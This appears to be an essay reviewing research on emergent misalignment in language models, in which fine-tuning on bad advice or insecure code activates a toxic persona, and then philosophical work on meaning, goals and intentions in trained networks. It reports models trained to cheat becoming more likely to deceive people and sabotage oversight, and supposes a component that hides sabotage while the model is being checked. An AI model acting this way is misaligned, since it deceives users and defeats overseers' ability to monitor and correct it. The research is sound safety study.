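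Reinforcement learning provides further support. When the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is only a score, so it contains much less information than thousands of written examples of bad advice. A few scores seem unlikely to teach a model a malicious character from nothing, but they could easily strengthen one it had already learned. One model rewarded for insecure code mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

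The misalignment was also easy to undo. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of it, and training on good health advice worked almost as well. We would expect this if the original fine-tuning had mainly changed which character the model wrote as, but a small change of another kind might be just as easy to reverse.

The researchers chose the toxic persona feature only after seeing which features had changed in the misaligned models. Its effect on the original GPT-4o shows that the feature existed before the bad training, but not that the training had to use it.

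### Removing the persona before training

Nadaf tried to settle this by finding the persona first. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a medium-sized model, read the same answers twice. An instruction before each answer described the speaker as reckless the first time and cautious the second. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker.

He did this in four subject areas, including code and extreme sports, and got a small group of directions, or subspace, for each. The four groups overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas random groups would overlap by less than 0.001. The model seems to represent a reckless speaker in much the same way whatever the subject. Nadaf saved these directions before any fine-tuning, then tested the effects of removing or adding them.

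| What Nadaf did | Misaligned answers | With random directions instead |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the model on bad advice | 27.7% | Not applicable |
| Removed the subspace throughout the fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Added the subspace to the model with no fine-tuning | Up to 45.4%, rising with the strength | None |
| Removed the subspace only after the fine-tuning | About a third fewer | No reduction |

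This is the most direct evidence that emergent misalignment reuses a subspace that existed before fine-tuning. In this model, misalignment did not develop without the subspace, and adding it was enough to produce misalignment without any training on bad data.

Nadaf also blocked the weights from changing along the subspace, which made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%). That would make sense if fine-tuning left the persona unchanged but changed how easily the rest of the network activates it. But this experiment trained fewer parts of the network than the others, so the comparison isn't exact.

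Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. Its success at this narrow task, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.902 to 0, though Nadaf had wanted to keep the drop within 5 points. He therefore can't tell whether he removed something specific to misalignment or the model's ability to play a bad character at all. If he removed that ability, the zero rate of broader misalignment is less impressive, since a model that can't learn the narrow task has nothing to generalise from.

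The subspace could also have come from either pretraining or later training, because Nadaf started with a model already fine-tuned to be a helpful assistant. It overlaps considerably with a direction that other researchers associate with acting as an assistant, although removing only the part that doesn't overlap worked just as well. Showing that the subspace came from pretraining would require finding it in a base model, which Nadaf didn't try.

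He tested as many random directions as real ones, but the network may use the random ones much less. Removing directions that the network uses heavily could do more damage regardless of what they represent. And after fine-tuning, removing the subspace eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Either the disposition can affect the answers in other ways by then, or removing the subspace is a weaker intervention at that stage.

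All these results come from one model. Nadaf reports that when Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt removed a similar direction during the training of two models of other sizes, misalignment fell in both. But when they pushed a model away from the direction during training instead of removing it, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They think the training compensated for the push.

### Villains on the web

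If pretraining did produce the personas, they should have some connection to what people write. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for this connection in four open-weight models. They first confirmed that single features could cause misalignment. The strongest was active on requests for the assistant to play an "uncensored" or "evil" character. Adding it made Google's Gemma 3 give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Random features from the same group of changed features almost never had this effect in the three models where they were tested.

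They then ran a million web pages through the models and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated these features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, stories about domination, and blog posts full of mockery. Some features responded more to a tone, such as cynicism, than to any subject.

Fine-tuning on these human-written pages didn't reliably make the models misaligned, even after the researchers turned the pages into answers to made-up questions. At most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third were incoherent. But when another language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, training on them produced up to about 11% misaligned answers and few incoherent ones. The content of the pages mattered. In Gemma 3, questions and answers inspired by the villainous pages led to 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with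 4.0% for those inspired by random pages.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the role of assistant, rather than creating a new one. If so, an assistant's answer in a villain's voice would do this better than a story about a villain, because the story doesn't link the villain to the assistant. This reading is plausible, but as the researchers point out, it might also matter that a language model wrote the more effective examples.

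Their search of the web can't show that such pages produced the features. The four models' training data are not public, so the researchers used another collection of web text instead. A feature could also respond strongly to villains without having come from stories about them. Testing this would require training a model from scratch without those pages, which the researchers couldn't afford.

### Whether personas get stronger or fall apart

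In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that bad training also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. They had models answer a morality questionnaire as 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The models answered every question ten times in each role, on a scale from 0 to 5.

After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Consistency also fell by 75% on average across four models, so that the same person might give quite different answers to the same question. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so the training had not simply made them less capable.

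Training on *secure* code had some of the same effects. It raised GPT-4o's extreme ratings to 48% and lowered consistency by 60% on average. Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning in general, and the rest is specific to the insecure code.

The models' answers when given no particular role are a stronger objection to the idea of a simple switch of character. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play a toxic character, the models rated care and fairness low. Most of the badly trained models, given no role, rated nearly everything high, including care and fairness, so they were not answering as the toxic characters had.

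Inside one of the models, characters also differed along fewer directions after the bad training. The number of directions was slightly lower than in the original model through most of the network, and about 10% lower in the last layer.

Costa and Vicente don't claim that their account replaces the toxic-persona explanation, and both changes could happen together. Their account alone doesn't explain why adding Nadaf's subspace to an undamaged model makes it misaligned, but it is a reason not to assume that a fully formed malicious character lies behind every bad answer. It also bears on whether the model has acquired a disposition to pursue anything. There is less reason to attribute an aim to a character that gives a different answer each time someone asks than to one that keeps favouring the same outcome.

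### From bad answers to pursuing something

A persona includes a preference for some recommendations over others, even on subjects the training never mentioned, so it is more like a disposition than backtracking is. But most of the evidence consists of single answers to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. If a model answers that it would seize power, that doesn't show it is *pursuing* power. To show that, someone would have to see it take steps towards power and find another way when one is blocked, as Lindsay did when her mother didn't pick her up.

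A preliminary result from Wang and colleagues suggests that a persona can affect what a model does as well as what it says. They trained models to cheat on real programming tasks. These models gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but they became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage attempts to oversee them. The toxic persona feature was also more active, though the researchers didn't show that the persona caused the deception.

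There is good evidence that fine-tuning can reuse a general tendency towards bad advice and malicious talk, but much less that it can reuse a disposition to bring about a particular result over many steps.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, proposed the persona selection model, a general account that would include emergent misalignment as one case. As Costa and Vicente summarise it, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character people talk to when they use a chatbot.

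On this account, every example in fine-tuning is evidence about what the Assistant is like. An assistant that hands over insecure code is more likely to be malicious or sarcastic than competent and honest, so the training shifts the Assistant towards such characters. But an assistant that writes the same code for a security course can be decent.

The toxic persona feature and Nadaf's experiments fit this account well. The evidence that the characters come from pretraining is less direct, resting mainly on what activates the features in ordinary text. Costa and Vicente's questionnaire results are harder to reconcile with it, since the misaligned models didn't answer like any of the toxic characters tested. The Assistant might have become some other character, or a muddled mixture, but the account is harder to test if any pattern of answers can count as a character.

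It also leaves open whether all of the system's agency lies in the character. An actor who plays a thief doesn't want the jewels, but does want to get paid. A language model might likewise have aims of its own besides those of the Assistant. Or the characters it writes as might be the only things in it that have aims.

Steering experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities. They show that changing the character changes how the model behaves, but an actor given a new part would also behave differently. Training on next-word prediction doesn't obviously lead a network to acquire aims beyond those of its characters, because it scores only how well the network predicts the text. Reinforcement learning might, because it rewards results no matter which character produces them. If a model kept working towards the same result while writing as characters as different as a saint and a villain,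 that would be evidence against locating all its agency in the character.

A model's personas may share skills even if they don't share dispositions. Backtracking would help almost any persona solve problems, so it could belong to the whole network even if the tendency to recommend crimes belongs to one persona. None of these studies tested whether backtracking works the same way in different personas. If it does, a malicious persona would be able to use the skills the model learned as a helpful assistant, whether or not the persona's aims amount to intentions.

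## What fixes the meaning of a trained network's internal states

Suppose engineers train a base model on novels, news stories, medical textbooks and web forums. One direction in its activations, H, becomes active when a text describes someone with crushing chest pain that spreads to the left arm. During pretraining, H helps the model predict words such as "heart attack" and "ambulance". A company then fine-tunes the model to answer medical questions, and H now affects whether the resulting chatbot tells people to call an ambulance.

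A woman tells the chatbot that she feels sick and exhausted and that her jaw aches. She is having a heart attack, but people who write such things usually go on to mention flu or a bad tooth. H stays inactive and the chatbot suggests rest. H's inactivity is an error if H is about people's hearts, but not if it is about which words are likely to come next.

H is an invented example, and it is tidier than most of what researchers find in real networks. But fine-tuning does reuse structures that first helped the network predict text, and we have to know what such a structure now represents to tell when it is wrong.

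### Whether a language model only predicts words

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that language models do more than predict the next token. If they are right, H may be about more than words. They point out that someone who reduces a model to next-token prediction could go further and say that it only multiplies numbers. Hardly anyone says so, because training adjusts the numbers until they predict tokens well. But engineers then adjust most chatbots to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning these chatbots also do those things.

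Grzankowski and colleagues think a new use gives a thing a new function only if someone reworks the thing for that use. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but after children began to play with it, the manufacturer changed it to make it a better toy, for example by adding colours. WD-40 was made to drive water out of machine parts, and many people now use it as a lubricant. As far as Grzankowski and colleagues know, the company hasn't changed the basic formula to make it lubricate better, so they think it is still "just a water displacer". Fine-tuning reworks a language model for a new use, so a chatbot is more like Play-Doh.

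Their other argument is that predicting tokens doesn't fully explain what a model can do. One model might answer questions about baseball and another might give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact can't explain why the baseball model can name the pitchers who had outstanding games in the 1970s but can't describe how to whisk an egg. A full explanation would have to include what each model learned from its training texts. "It predicts the next token" leaves that out, even if we add that the two models learned from different texts.

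Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, explains why training on prediction produces other abilities. Working out what a character in a story wants and which events the character knows about helps a model predict what the character will say next. Nolfi compares this to natural selection, which produced walking and flying as side effects of replication.

These arguments are convincing against the claim that language models "just" predict words, but they don't show that H is about hearts. Grzankowski and colleagues leave open whether language models are sensitive to meaning, and the structure they describe consists of associations among tokens. A network could do much more than predict words without any of its states being about anything other than words.

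### Meaning from a history of training

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states of language models are about the world, whether or not anyone interprets them. They apply an idea philosophers developed for animals, that a state's content depends on the function it was selected to perform. In the final version (2026), the state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

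The condition about information looks hard to meet, because the model has never met a patient. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. Similarly, doctors saw patients and wrote about them, and the model learned from what they wrote. H therefore carries some indirect information about heart attacks. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model trained on text depends on people's reports for everything, and that this makes it substantially different from animals.

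Whether H meets the selection condition depends on what training rewards. Pretraining scores a model only on whether it predicts the text. When a character in a novel clutches his chest, H helps predict the next sentence even though no real heart attack has occurred. Pretraining would have kept H because it helps predict text about both fictional and real patients, so it is hard to see how pretraining alone could give H the function of carrying information about real heart attacks.

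Fine-tuning can introduce a different standard. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the rewards depend on how people rank the model's answers, and their criteria usually include truthfulness. If true answers about heart attacks tend to score higher, this training will favour internal states that help the model give them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. H would then be about heart attacks and would be wrong about the woman with the aching jaw.

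They argue more tentatively that pretraining is sometimes enough to fix what a network's internal states mean, especially for games. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and there is good evidence that it learned to track the board. The rules determine which moves can come next, so tracking the board is an efficient way to predict them. Medical writing follows no such rules, and it contains rumours, mistakes and fiction.

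The argument from fine-tuning has a weak point, because the people who rank answers rely on what they already believe or can look up, and don't examine patients. If most of them believe that a heart attack always causes chest pain, training will reward answers that repeat this mistake. H's function could then seem to be to track what the raters believe. This is much like the dispute about the frog's signal. Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer is more plausible when the raters are doctors, since doctors' opinions about heart attacks depend heavily on what happens to patients.

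Other critics doubt the whole approach. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that a connection to things in the world is what matters, but considers the problem unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without such a connection. In one sense they could, because a network with the same weights would give the same answers whatever its history, just as Swampman would talk exactly like Davidson. But the history is meant to explain why the network came to have states that track heart attacks, not to improve its answers.

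In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that keep a machine's temperature steady, until their internal states guide them successfully, and he asks how trained networks differ. There may be no difference in kind. If a bacterium's magnets can represent something, then a controller's state might too, as long as its content is very simple. People who find that absurd will probably require more than a selected function before they accept that a network's states have meaning.

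### Which stage of training counts

Pretraining produced H, and fine-tuning reused it. If a state could get its function only from the process that first built it, H would still be about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't restrict functions in this way. They write that states which help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning *because* they carry information that matters to success. Their account resembles the recent-history theory of function.

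H might survive fine-tuning only because none of the training examples involved chests, and not because fine-tuning maintained it. H would then be like the eyes of fish in permanent darkness, which are still there although nothing now maintains them. To test whether fine-tuning maintains H, a researcher could weaken H partway through and see whether further training restores it.

Engineers also sometimes freeze a model's original weights and train only a small addition to the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a similar case, SayCan, a robot system in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for the robot. They argue that the robot's movements do not connect the model's states to the world, because nobody trained the model on whether those movements succeeded.

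By the same reasoning, a frozen H would get no function of its own from medical fine-tuning. But the new connections that respond to H would, because training kept them for making the chatbot recommend an ambulance at the right times. Likewise, the evolved radio's switch settings gained a function, but its metal tracks did not. On Millikan's theory, this new use of H could make it about heart attacks, while on Neander's, H would still be about whatever training first made it respond to, perhaps descriptions of chest pain. So H's training history doesn't fix its meaning unless we also choose between these theories.

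Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt can also give a model's states a function. A doctor might show a model ten cases with the correct diagnoses and then ask about an eleventh. The model's success now depends on a real patient's condition, so in their view its states can have a function for as long as the conversation lasts. They cite research suggesting that learning from examples in a prompt works much like a round of training, although it doesn't change the weights. But that function seems to come largely from the doctor, who has decided what the answers are for.

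### Meaning from what people use a system for

Perhaps the user's purpose is enough by itself to fix what a system's internal states mean. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference, points out that AI systems are artefacts, which people make and use for their own ends. It defines a system's deployment function as whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained only to predict text.

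Each part of the system then has a deployment function too, which is whatever it does to help the system fulfil its own. Suppose a hospital uses the medical chatbot to advise patients, and H helps by carrying information about heart attacks. Then carrying that information is H's function, and H misrepresented the woman's case. We can conclude this without knowing how the engineers trained the model.

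The philosopher Hurshman argued in 2024 that people's intentions can't give functions to the components of an opaque network, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. The conference paper replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Researchers have found that certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the structures help it do so. The paper concludes that forming these structures is the minerals' function.

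This is a good reply to Hurshman, since it would be strange if the minerals had acquired a purpose only when someone looked at them under a microscope. But the reply doesn't favour deployment functions over selected ones. Roman builders presumably kept using the recipe because earlier structures had lasted, in which case the minerals also have a selected function.

The paper argues that an account of functions for AI systems should meet three requirements:

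- It should allow a component to malfunction, which plain role functions don't. Because people *want* the chatbot to give good advice, a component that doesn't make its usual contribution is failing.
- It should allow a component to misrepresent, which H does if it has the function of carrying information about heart attacks and fails to carry it.
- It should fit what researchers are trying to explain when they study the inside of a network. They mostly want to predict failures, correct them and build more useful systems, so they care about what a component does for the system's present tasks.

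The paper accepts that selected functions meet the requirements about malfunction and misrepresentation, but claims that only deployment functions also meet the requirement about explanation.

Whether deployment functions allow for malfunction is less clear than it seems. The hospital's purpose implies that the chatbot failed the woman, but it doesn't identify which component failed. Attributing the failure to H requires knowing what H usually contributes, which depends on how H has worked on other occasions or how similar components work in other networks. Boorse needed the same kind of comparison for diseased hearts.

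Deployment functions can also change easily. Suppose television writers start using the same chatbot to check whether viewers will realise that a character is having a heart attack. H now helps by carrying information about how a scene will come across, so that is what it represents when the writers use it. The network itself hasn't changed, just as the coin detector didn't change in Panama. If deployment functions fixed H's meaning, that meaning would come entirely from its users, and trained networks would not support claim (a), that states with meaning can come from processes that have none.

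Such quick changes seem right for ordinary products. Many people would say WD-40 is a lubricant because people buy it as one, whatever its makers did to the formula. But a can of WD-40 doesn't do anything that depends on what it represents, whereas the chatbot's advice may depend on what H represents.

### Information a network contains and information it uses

On either account, H can represent heart attacks only if the chatbot uses it in some way. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation" and distinguish four things that may be true of an internal state: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's tasks, it has a format that other parts of the system could use, and those parts do use it.

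Researchers often test whether a network's activations hold information in a usable format by training a simple program to read it from them. If such a program could tell from H whether a text describes a heart attack, the chatbot could in principle use H for the same purpose, but it might not. To find out, researchers would have to change H and see whether the chatbot's advice changes.

Baker and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can succeed if the original model contains the right information in a usable format, even if that model never used it. If the original model never used H, then pretraining can't have kept H for its help in predicting text. On the training-history account, H would have represented nothing until fine-tuning made the model use it.

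The chatbot can also fail in different places, since H might be inactive when someone has a heart attack, or it might be active while the rest of the network responds in the wrong way. Baker and colleagues call the second failure misuse and compare it to wearing prism glasses, which distort a person's view. The person's visual system still has plenty of information about where an object is, but the hand reaches to one side of it.

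Showing that the chatbot uses H doesn't determine what H represents. If the chatbot stops recommending ambulances when researchers remove H, H might represent a heart attack, or a writer who is about to mention one. It might even represent something with no ordinary name, such as any trouble that makes people suddenly write in an urgent tone, including house fires and gas leaks.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the contents of a network's internal states may be partly "alien", because its training is so unlike a human life. Nolfi expects a network that learns to predict human writing to develop only abilities that people have, since those are enough to understand what people write. Both views could be right, because a network might use familiar abilities but divide the world into unfamiliar categories.

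### When training and use pull apart

Now suppose the company fine-tunes its chatbot on ratings from ordinary users. People frightened about their hearts give high ratings to answers that take their fear seriously, while calm people give low ratings to answers that alarm them. After this training, H responds strongly to signs of fear and only weakly to symptoms. A hospital then uses the chatbot to decide who needs an ambulance. A man who is having a heart attack calmly mentions pressure in his chest and left arm. H stays inactive, and the chatbot tells him to rest.

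| Situation | What H represents if training history decides | What H represents if people's use decides |
|---|---|---|
| Base model that engineers use to predict text | Probably which words come next | Which words come next |
| Chatbot trained for accuracy, used by a hospital | Heart attacks | Heart attacks |
| Chatbot trained for accuracy, used by television writers | Heart attacks | How a scene will come across |
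| Chatbot trained to please frightened users, used by a hospital | Whether the user is frightened | Heart attacks, if H helps to detect them |

If H's meaning depends on its training, H was right about the calm man, because he wasn't frightened. This explains why the chatbot will miss other calm patients and will probably send frightened people with indigestion to hospital. But the explanation relies on knowing why training kept H, and a company may have only ratings, with no record of the users' reasons for them. H's content also can't show that the chatbot failed the man, since H did what training had kept it for. We can call the advice a failure only by referring to what the hospital wanted.

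If H's meaning depends on use, H may have been wrong about the man. Frightened people are presumably somewhat more likely than calm ones to be having a heart attack, so H still gives the hospital a little information about heart attacks. But someone could equally say that H contributes by carrying information about fear, and was therefore right about him. The definition of a deployment function doesn't settle which description to use.

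If fear turns out to have nothing to do with heart attacks, H contributes nothing to what the hospital wants, so it has no deployment function and can't be wrong about any patient. This has the strange result that a component could misrepresent patients if it were slightly unreliable but not if it were completely useless. The hospital has never heard of H and intends only that the chatbot give good advice, so its intentions don't seem to support the reply that H is *supposed* to detect heart attacks even if it never does.

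Deployment functions are even less able to explain what a state represents when that state helps a system do things nobody wants. Suppose one of the models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat had a component that became active when someone seemed to be checking the model's work and stopped the model from sabotaging oversight until the check was over. This component wouldn't help with anything people use the model for, so it would have no deployment function and, on this account, would represent nothing.

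That can't be the right result for anyone studying the model's safety. The obvious explanation of the model's behaviour is that the component represents being watched, and researchers would have good reason to look for it. The training-history account allows this explanation if training kept the component because it helped the model earn rewards, since training often rewards cheating that nobody notices. So the conference paper's claim that deployment functions fit researchers' aims better holds only while a system does, or at least tries to do, what its users want.

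We can therefore judge the chatbot's advice by the hospital's purpose, but that purpose is a poor guide to what H represents. What H represents seems to depend on why training preserved it and how the rest of the network uses it. If the hospital's staff assumed that H detected heart attacks just because they needed it to, they would have no reason to expect H to fail when the next calm patient wrote in.

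## Whether a trained system can have intentions of its own

Even if the chatbot's internal state H is about heart attacks, the chatbot may not intend to help anyone when it recommends an ambulance, because a state can be about something without committing the system to anything. Anyone who thinks that trained systems have aims of their own also has to explain how the systems' states lead them to act.

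### Learning what an action leads to

Fred Dretske thought that learning distinguishes acting from merely reacting. On his account, a system acts when it has learned to respond to an inner state, partly because that state correlates with something in the world. For example, part of a bird's visual system becomes active when a red pellet is in view. If the pellets taste good, the bird learns to peck whenever that part is active. A thermostat also responds to an inner state, but it merely reacts because it didn't learn to respond that way.

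Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that this account is too broad. AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, satisfies it. Some pattern inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. But AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Having a function doesn't make it an agent, since a heart also has a function and isn't an agent.

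Butlin thinks AlexNet isn't an agent because it can't learn what its outputs lead to. Its engineers used supervised learning, in which a program supplies the right answer after each picture. AlexNet's own answer has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system gets only a score, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. To do well, it may have to accept a lower score now to get a higher one later.

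One method, called Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

error = reward just received + discount × estimated value of the best next action − old estimate

The discount is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In a simple game, taking a small coin earns 1 point and ends the game. Opening a door earns nothing but leads to a large coin worth 10 points, and taking that coin also ends the game. All the estimates start at zero. When the system first takes the large coin, its estimate for doing so goes up. The next time it opens the door, the error is positive although the door earned nothing, so the estimate for the door goes up too. With a discount of 0.9, the estimates eventually approach 10 for the large coin, 9 for the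 door and 1 for the small coin. The system now opens the door because doing so leads to the large coin.

Butlin's argument has roughly these steps:

1. An agent has goals, and its actions are better or worse depending on whether they serve them.
2. A history of learning can set such standards, as natural selection does for organs.
3. Learning gives a whole system a goal only if it favours outputs for what they contribute over an episode of interaction with the world.
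4. Reinforcement learning does this, and supervised learning doesn't.
5. So reinforcement learning can produce agents with goals, and supervised learning can't.

| System | Agent, according to Butlin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | Its answers don't affect its later inputs |
| A network that learned Atari games from the score | Yes | It learned to choose moves for what they lead to |
| The same network after its training has stopped | Yes | That learning still explains its moves |
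| A program that learns which slot machine pays best | Generally no | Its choices don't change the situation it faces |
| A program that plans with a model its programmer supplied | No | It hasn't learned anything |
| A network trained to copy the Atari player's moves | No | Its own training wasn't sensitive to what the moves lead to |
| A base model | No | Its outputs don't affect its inputs during training |

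The copy is the hardest case to accept because it could play exactly as well as the original. Butlin accepts this result and also thinks Swampman would not be an agent at first. People who care only about what a system can do now will probably reject step 2.

Many language models have had both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Each token a base model produces becomes part of its input, so planning ahead would be useful. But Butlin points out that pretraining never rewards the model for planning ahead. He mentions that reinforcement learning can improve such models, but does not discuss whether it turns them into agents.

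The answer partly depends on what counts as one output. If a whole reply is one output, and the next prompt comes from somebody else, training by reward resembles the slot machine example. If each token is an output, every token changes the input for the next, and rewarding the finished reply favours tokens that help later. Butlin treats a translation program's whole sentence as its output, which suggests counting a short reply as one output. But some models learn to program by running tests and reading the results before they write more code, so their inputs clearly depend on what they did earlier. If engineers reward only the final success, training favours running a test because it helps the model succeed later, just as Q-learning favours opening the door.

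On Butlin's account, some language models are probably agents, but when two models behave alike, only one of them may be an agent. Ward and colleagues found an old backtracking signal in a reasoning model that had learned by imitating a stronger model, so that model would be like the copy of the Atari player. A model that learned to backtrack because backtracking earned rewards could be an agent, even if it wrote "Wait" in the same places. Similarly, a base model can learn to write as a scheming villain without any training that favours scheming for its results.

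Goals in Butlin's sense are also less than intentions. He says that his account doesn't describe having a goal in mind, and doesn't use it to separate goal-directed actions from habits. If the large coin is made worthless after training has stopped, the system will keep opening the door, like a practised rat that keeps pressing the lever for food it now dislikes. A system that learned a model of its surroundings and looked ahead could avoid this if it also took account of the coin's new value. Reinforcement learning can therefore explain why a system acts as it does without showing that the system represents an outcome and acts to bring it about.

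### Whether language models act consistently enough

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, which they think require both representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They are fairly confident that the models have representations, arguing that they meet five conditions drawn from different theories: their inner states carry information, cause behaviour, support reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. In Othello-GPT, for instance, simple programs could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. They also cite less favourable evidence, including a suggestion that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few principles.

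They are less sure about dispositions to act. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, do well by this standard. They divide a job into parts, write a plan, test their work and try another approach when a test fails. This behaviour has the plasticity and persistence that Nagel described, and the written plan guides later steps somewhat as an intention would.

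But a small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious problem. They suggest two replies. Each session might contain a separate agent, so that one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another is writing. Or all the sessions might share a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Inconsistent answers would then suggest that the model doesn't always say what it believes, rather than that it has no beliefs.

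The idea of separate agents is more promising, because an intention, by definition, doesn't have to last more than a few hours. A goal of pleasing the user is harder to test, since almost any answer might please somebody. It also fits badly with emergent misalignment, because a person who asks an ordinary question is unlikely to be pleased by praise for dictators. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence on dispositions to act is still inconclusive.

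### Whether meaningful words require intentions

Another argument starts from what language models write. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the idea that a language model could be a tool for passing on what people have written, like a photocopier. On this view, even a new sentence could get its meaning from people, because its words come from human text and training has made the model sensitive to which combinations of words readers can understand.

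New names are a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. This is recognisably Robespierre, though presumably nobody had ever called him that. A model could also draw a picture with keyboard characters and name its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

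If these names refer to something, they can't have inherited this from the same names in the training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider four other ways that people could be responsible:

- People who rate a model's answers might give its words their reference, but models without this training can probably invent names too.
- The creators might intend the model's words to refer. But one team could build a model to measure the probability of sentences and another could build the same model as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
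- The person who wrote the prompt might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But the same prompt could come from a random process.
- Readers might supply the reference. But a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain would then be using an English word.

On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name has to intend to use it for a particular thing. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count a model's introduction of new names as some evidence that it has intentions. They mean this in the interpretationist sense, in which a system has intentions if attributing them to it gives accurate predictions in a wide range of situations and makes those predictions easy to work out. The system doesn't have to be conscious. Saying that an apple wants to fall fails this test, because we can predict much more with the theory of gravity.

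On Millikan's theory, a honeybee's dance can be about a new place without the bee intending anything. Likewise, if training has given a language model a mechanism for introducing names as people do, "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre without the model intending it to. New names are therefore better evidence that a model's words can have meanings nobody gave them than that the model has intentions.

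*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) also connects meaning with intention but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues from two premises: words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and language models can't have such intentions. If both are true, what a chatbot writes has no literal meaning.

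Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, and everyone around her assumes she means the cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this is true of all words, since marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves and could belong to any number of possible languages. The intention can be unconscious, as long as Sita's thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

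Other philosophers reply that a speaker can refer to someone just by picking up a name from people who already use it. Lucy can talk about the mathematician Peano even if her only belief about him, which she got from an unreliable website, is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that she must at least intend to use the name as others do. In Saul Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor.

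Their second premise is weaker. As they point out, a language model gives "bat" the same numerical code whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but only at the beginning of the process. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network then adjusts the numbers for a word in light of the other words in the text. The activations for "bat" can therefore differ between a story about caves and a report of a cricket match. If researchers replaced the animal pattern with the cricket pattern and the model went on to write about wickets, the model would have something close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention, an inner state that explains its choice of words.

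They could still deny that this state is about bats. Training, they argue, rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so if it has any beliefs, they are about tokens. They also imagine people whose language looks exactly like English but has different meanings. A model trained on their writing would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so meaning seems to make no difference. But on theories based on history, identical systems can have states with different contents, as Swampman and Davidson do. This objection therefore depends on the dispute about H and isn't a separate reason to think that models lack intentions.

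A chatbot could intend to do something other than communicate even if its words were meaningless, just as a young ape can want a ride before it has a gesture to ask for one.

### Sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models can't commit themselves to anything. When someone makes a promise, she takes it as her own, can tell later whether she has kept it, and can be asked to justify herself if she hasn't. Someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program then selects one, often partly at random. The model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking one, without treating either statement as binding.

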